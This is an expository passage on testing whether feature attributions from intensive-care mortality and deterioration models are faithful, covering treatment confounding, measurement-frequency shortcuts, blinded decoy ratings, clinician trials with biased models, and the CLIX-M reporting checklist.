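Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is 92% at hour 10. A nurse starts oxygen, and the saturation is 98% at hour 11. The model, which has no input for oxygen therapy, raises its log-odds of death from −2.0 to −1.4. With the hour-10 record as the baseline, saturation receives an attribution of +0.3. This violates the clinicians' written expectation that a rise from 92% to 98% should lower the risk. The violation could have four causes, each needing a different test.

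| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty attribution | Change only the saturation and rerun the model | The risk moves in the opposite direction to the attribution |
| Data artefact | Trace the values to the original chart, correct them and rerun | The effect disappears in verified records |
| Confounding by treatment | Add oxygen therapy as an input and retrain | The positive credit moves from saturation to oxygen |
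| Gap in the expectations | Compare outcomes among patients on similar amounts of oxygen, then repeat in new data | A high saturation goes with worse outcomes in some group |

The analyst first checks the attribution by swapping the saturation values between the two records. Putting 92% into the hour-11 record lowers the log-odds from −1.4 to −1.7, and putting 98% into the hour-10 record raises them from −2.0 to −1.7. The higher saturation adds 0.3 both times, so the attribution has the right sign and the model does predict higher risk when saturation rises. If the higher saturation had lowered the risk both times, the attribution would have been suspect. If it had raised the risk in one record and lowered it in the other, the effect of saturation would depend on the other inputs, and no single sign would describe it.

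The analyst should next check the original chart. The 98% might come from a blood sample that the software merged with the fingertip readings, or from a reading filed under the wrong hour. Correcting one patient's record shows whether the error affected that prediction. The network may also have learned from the same error in thousands of training records, so the analyst should check whether the effect persists after retraining on verified readings.

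If the data are sound, treatment is the most likely explanation. Patients who need oxygen are sicker than those who don't, and the model can infer from a sudden jump in saturation that someone has probably started oxygen. NEWS2 accounts for this by adding 2 points for any patient on oxygen. At hour 10 the patient scores 2 points for a saturation of 92%. At hour 11 the saturation scores 0 but the oxygen scores 2, so the total stays at 2. If the saturation had started at 94%, the total would have risen from 1 to 2.

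To test this explanation, the analyst adds oxygen flow to the inputs and retrains. If saturation now gets an attribution of −0.2 and oxygen gets +0.5, the first model was probably using saturation as a stand-in for treatment. This is strong evidence but not proof, because retraining produces a different model. The +0.5 is an association and doesn't mean that oxygen harms patients.

The clinicians may also have missed an exception. Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide when they receive too much oxygen. For patients with a target saturation of 88–92%, NEWS2 has a separate scale that gives 3 points to a saturation of 98% on oxygen. If the positive attributions are concentrated in these patients, and those with high saturations do worse than similar patients within the target range, the model may have learned something missing from the table. The clinicians can then amend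 the table, but they should record that they did so after seeing the results and test the new rule on other patients.

### Treatments and measurements as signs of concern

Treatments are among the strongest predictors in intensive care because they reflect what clinicians already think about the patient. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) used ten variables from 4,608 patients to predict whether a patient would soon need a breathing tube. The final model, a random forest, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its most influential input was the current concentration of inspired oxygen. Staff usually increase the oxygen before deciding to insert a tube, so the model may partly be detecting the early stages of the decision it predicts.

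Vasopressor doses can carry similar information. In *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained LSTM models with attention on 58,323 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and 118,021 from eICU. They explained the models with IG, using zeros as the baseline. For hourly predictions of death within 24 hours, the leading variables included saturation, systolic pressure, lactate and diastolic pressure in MIMIC-IV, and level of consciousness, systolic pressure and lactate in eICU. Vasopressors were in the top 20 in both datasets.

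Zheng and colleagues also followed one patient who died. While the predicted risk was high, attributions were consistently high for both the dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and the flag that showed whether a value was recorded. They interpret this as a sign of unstable circulation, which is reasonable.

Their inputs also included a flag for every measurement and the time since the last one. Zheng and colleagues note that a missing blood pH may mean a clinician saw no need for further tests. Conversely, a nurse who is worried about a patient may check blood pressure every 15 minutes instead of every hour, and a model can learn to treat four readings an hour as a warning.

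An analyst can test this by leaving every value unchanged and altering only the record of when staff took measurements. If removing the flags for the extra measurements lowers the predicted risk, the model is responding to staff attention. That may improve its accuracy in the hospital where it was trained, but the signal could disappear in a hospital that measures every patient every 15 minutes. The model could also create a feedback loop, in which an alert leads nurses to measure more often and the extra measurements raise the predicted risk again.

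The hourly models of Zheng and colleagues, using only variables found in both MIMIC-IV and eICU, had AUCs of 0.90 in MIMIC-IV and 0.87 in eICU. The AUC was 0.85 when they trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU, and 0.83 when they trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV. Different measurement habits may explain part of the drop, but so may differences in patients and treatments.

The study also filled many gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between two measurements and may introduce an artefact. If lactate is 2.0 at hour 8 and 6.0 at hour 12, the value for hour 10 becomes 4.0, although the 6.0 has not been measured yet. Unless the software refills the gaps at each prediction using only earlier data, a plausible attribution to lactate at hour 10 could depend on a later measurement.

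### What published clinical checks can show

The design of a study can make plausible attributions almost inevitable. Na Pattalung and colleagues trained their networks on the last 48 hours before death or discharge from intensive care. Their best network, a GRU, reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91. But vital signs usually deteriorate before death and stabilize before discharge, so almost any working model would associate low blood pressure and low oxygen saturation with death. Clinicians using the model can't select the same 48-hour window, because they don't know in advance when a patient will die or be discharged.

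The paper's first single-patient example follows the expected pattern. The predicted risk was 0.86. Several blood tests had worsened 40 hours before death, and heart rate had risen and saturation and blood pressure had fallen four hours before death. In the second example, a large rise in creatinine stood out, even though creatinine was among the least important variables overall. The paper supports this low ranking by citing earlier research in which creatinine had no significant effect on mortality, then presents its importance in this patient as a useful individual insight. Both may be true, but a check that accepts either result can't show that an attribution is wrong.

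Kim and colleagues checked their method, SWING, on one MIMIC-III case that they describe as representative. Sharp falls in systolic pressure and blood pH raised the predicted risk, and a rise in oxygen saturation lowered it. All three directions match ordinary clinical expectations, but the sources cited for blood pressure and saturation offer limited support. The first is a report of a single patient with right heart failure. The second is a trial of oxygen targets in ventilated adults, which found no difference in ventilator-free days between lower, intermediate and higher targets. Kim and colleagues also don't mention whether the patient had just started oxygen, which could change what a rise in saturation means.

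Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of adults with sepsis in intensive care. Sixty-four reported explanations, most often from SHAP and usually as a ranking of variables across all patients. Few studies connected the explanations to risk thresholds, treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or use in daily work. Only three included any prospective evaluation, and the reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias. Sixty-nine used data from MIMIC, so the repeated finding that lactate and vasopressors matter comes largely from one Boston hospital.

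Clinicians often play no part in the check. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that only 18 of 62 studies explicitly reported clinical validation through physician feedback. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found 31 studies that evaluated explanations with people, typically small groups of clinicians.

### Why a plausible attribution is weak evidence

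A wrong attribution can easily look right, because most variables in a clinical model are there for good medical reasons. Suppose clinicians would accept 12 of a model's 17 variables as leading causes of a high risk. If the variables were ranked at random, the top three would all be acceptable 32% of the time. A researcher who ranked them at random for each of ten patients and published the best example would have a 98% chance of showing a top three that looked fully plausible.

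Clinicians' approval of an attribution is weaker evidence that it is faithful when they also approve many unfaithful ones. For example, if they accept 90% of faithful attributions and 60% of unfaithful ones, their approval raises the probability that an attribution is faithful from 50% to only 60%.

Researchers can also make attributions more plausible without improving the model. A method by He and colleagues estimates attributions with a regression similar to KernelSHAP's, but adds interactions between pairs of inputs and penalties for explanations that break medical rules, such as one in which falling blood glucose leads to more insulin. Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. The share of the experts' leading factors that appeared in the top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, and the share of items with the right factor,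 direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

The blinding makes this good evidence that the new explanations are more plausible. But the penalties left the network that recommended the doses unchanged and altered only the explanations. If the network did raise the insulin dose when glucose fell, which could be dangerous, the penalties would tend to hide it. It is therefore safer to use clinical rules to test an attribution than to build them into the method that produces it.

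Another mistake is to treat a plausible pattern as proof of a biological mechanism. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* asked clinicians to compare the decision paths of a model that predicts blood glucose with standard protocols, and checked the model's thresholds against the literature. It concluded that the patterns reflect mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations. Agreement with protocols can't establish a mechanism, because a model trained on patients whose doctors follow those protocols may reproduce the protocols.

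### Blinded ratings with decoys

A better test mixes real attributions with decoys in the same format and asks clinicians to rate them all without knowing which are real. If the decoys score as well as the real ones, the ratings contain no information about the attribution method. Useful decoys include:

- the patient's own attributions, shuffled among the variables
- the attributions of another patient with a similar predicted risk
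- attributions from a copy of the network with random weights
- a map that ranks each reading by its distance from normal and ignores the model entirely.

The distance map is the hardest for IG to beat. Clinicians expect abnormal readings to matter, and the two maps may look alike because IG multiplies each gradient by the reading's distance from the baseline. If clinicians can't tell them apart, their approval of the IG map shows only that it highlights abnormal values.

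Suppose clinicians see 40 pairs of maps, each from a different patient, and choose the more sensible map in each pair. If they guessed, they would pick the real one about 20 times and would have only about a 2% chance of picking it 27 times or more. If several clinicians rate the same pairs, the analysis has to account for their answers not being independent. It would also be useful to record which vital signs led them to choose a decoy.

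He and colleagues used decoys to study decisions rather than ratings. In ten cases, they shuffled the contributions among the features, had experts remove any items that might be plausible in rare situations, and showed the results to clinicians without telling them the explanations were false. The benefit of the explanations, measured by combining dosing accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior doctors were especially vulnerable. The sample was small, but the results suggest that people act on false explanations, so such experiments should use past cases rather than patients currently under treatment.

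### Do explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Without any model, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw three cases with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

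| Model shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes a moderate benefit, but clinicians with explanations still did much worse than clinicians with no model. This happened even though the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

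These explanations were highlighted regions of X-rays, so the result may not carry over to a grid of vital signs. A heat map of a recurrent network's attributions could be easier to check because each cell has a name and a number, or harder because there are thousands of cells and clinicians have little time.

Other experiments also found that explanations improve clinicians' accuracy little beyond what the prediction alone achieves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, and the last increase wasn't statistically significant. In He and colleagues' study of eight clinicians, the average dosing error fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with a recommended dose and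 0.89 with an explanation as well, but the second drop wasn't significant either. These clinicians saw the same cases under each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Their confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Higher confidence is dangerous when the model is wrong. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) likewise found that clinicians accepted a model's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP. Greater acceptance isn't evidence of better decisions unless the study also measures whether clinicians reject bad advice. Explanations also don't always increase trust. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten studies in which explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect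 in three, and could raise or lower it in two.

Clinicians can also prefer a display that they understand less well. In the intubation study, 206 clinicians compared three displays of SHAP values over time: a force plot, a bar chart and a heat map that combined each measurement with its attribution. About 55% preferred the heat map, and it scored highest for perceived usefulness. But clinicians answered only 76% of the comprehension questions about it correctly, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart.

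A trial for a vital-sign model could borrow the design of *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. In that study, each intensive-care doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for different patients under all four conditions: patient data alone, information from other doctors, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with feature importances. Adding cases with deliberately incorrect model outputs would show whether the explanations help doctors notice the errors.

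### The CLIX-M checklist

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a standard way to report such evaluations. They based the checklist on a qualitative study and earlier literature. Its 14 items cover the purpose of the explanations, their clinical value, their reliability and their use in improving the model. Clinicians rate three clinical attributes on four-point scales:

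- domain relevance, from very irrelevant to very relevant
- coherence with clinical reasoning, from very incoherent to very coherent
- actionability, from not actionable to highly actionable.

The checklist recommends using several raters and advises against adding the three scores, because they measure different things. A long hospital stay, for instance, may be a relevant predictor of deterioration, but clinicians can't do anything about it. Brankovic and colleagues also warn that different methods may emphasise different vital signs that reflect the same problem, such as respiratory rate and oxygen flow. This is a reason to judge related measurements together, as with the three blood pressures.

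Other items cover confidence intervals, agreement between methods on features and signs, causal limits, and a comparison of the main contributors in correct and incorrect predictions. The item on correctness includes a comparison with ground truth, but only where it exists. No item specifically requires a deletion or randomisation test, so researchers could complete the checklist with plausible attributions that don't describe their model. An analyst should therefore complete the faithfulness tests first and report them alongside the checklist.

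The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues guidelines for reporting health research, now lists CLIX-M. Brankovic and colleagues still call it provisional and plan a wider consensus process with outside experts.

### What developers can see that clinicians can't

Attributions can still help developers find faults, despite the disappointing results at the bedside. A clinician has to make decisions about one patient at a time, often under pressure, while a developer can compare thousands of patients, alter the inputs and retrain the model. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant parts of the image. A developer who saw the same irrelevant area highlighted in hundreds of X-rays would have good reason to investigate.

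For a vital-sign model, the developer might find that the number of recorded measurements ranks above any of the measured values. The developer would then change the counts while leaving the values alone, retrain the model without the counts, and test the new model in another hospital. If accuracy falls in the first hospital but not elsewhere, the counts were probably a shortcut specific to the first hospital. CLIX-M supports using attributions to find faults, with separate items on bias and troubleshooting, and Brankovic and colleagues accept that the clinical ratings may matter little if that is the only aim.

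Developers and clinicians also look for different things. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study with 112 clinicians and developers, in which developers treated the training data as the source of truth and looked for new patterns, while clinicians relied on medical knowledge and the patient's circumstances. A developer may therefore see a strong attribution to oxygen saturation as a new finding, while an intensive-care nurse would recognise that someone had just started giving the patient oxygen.
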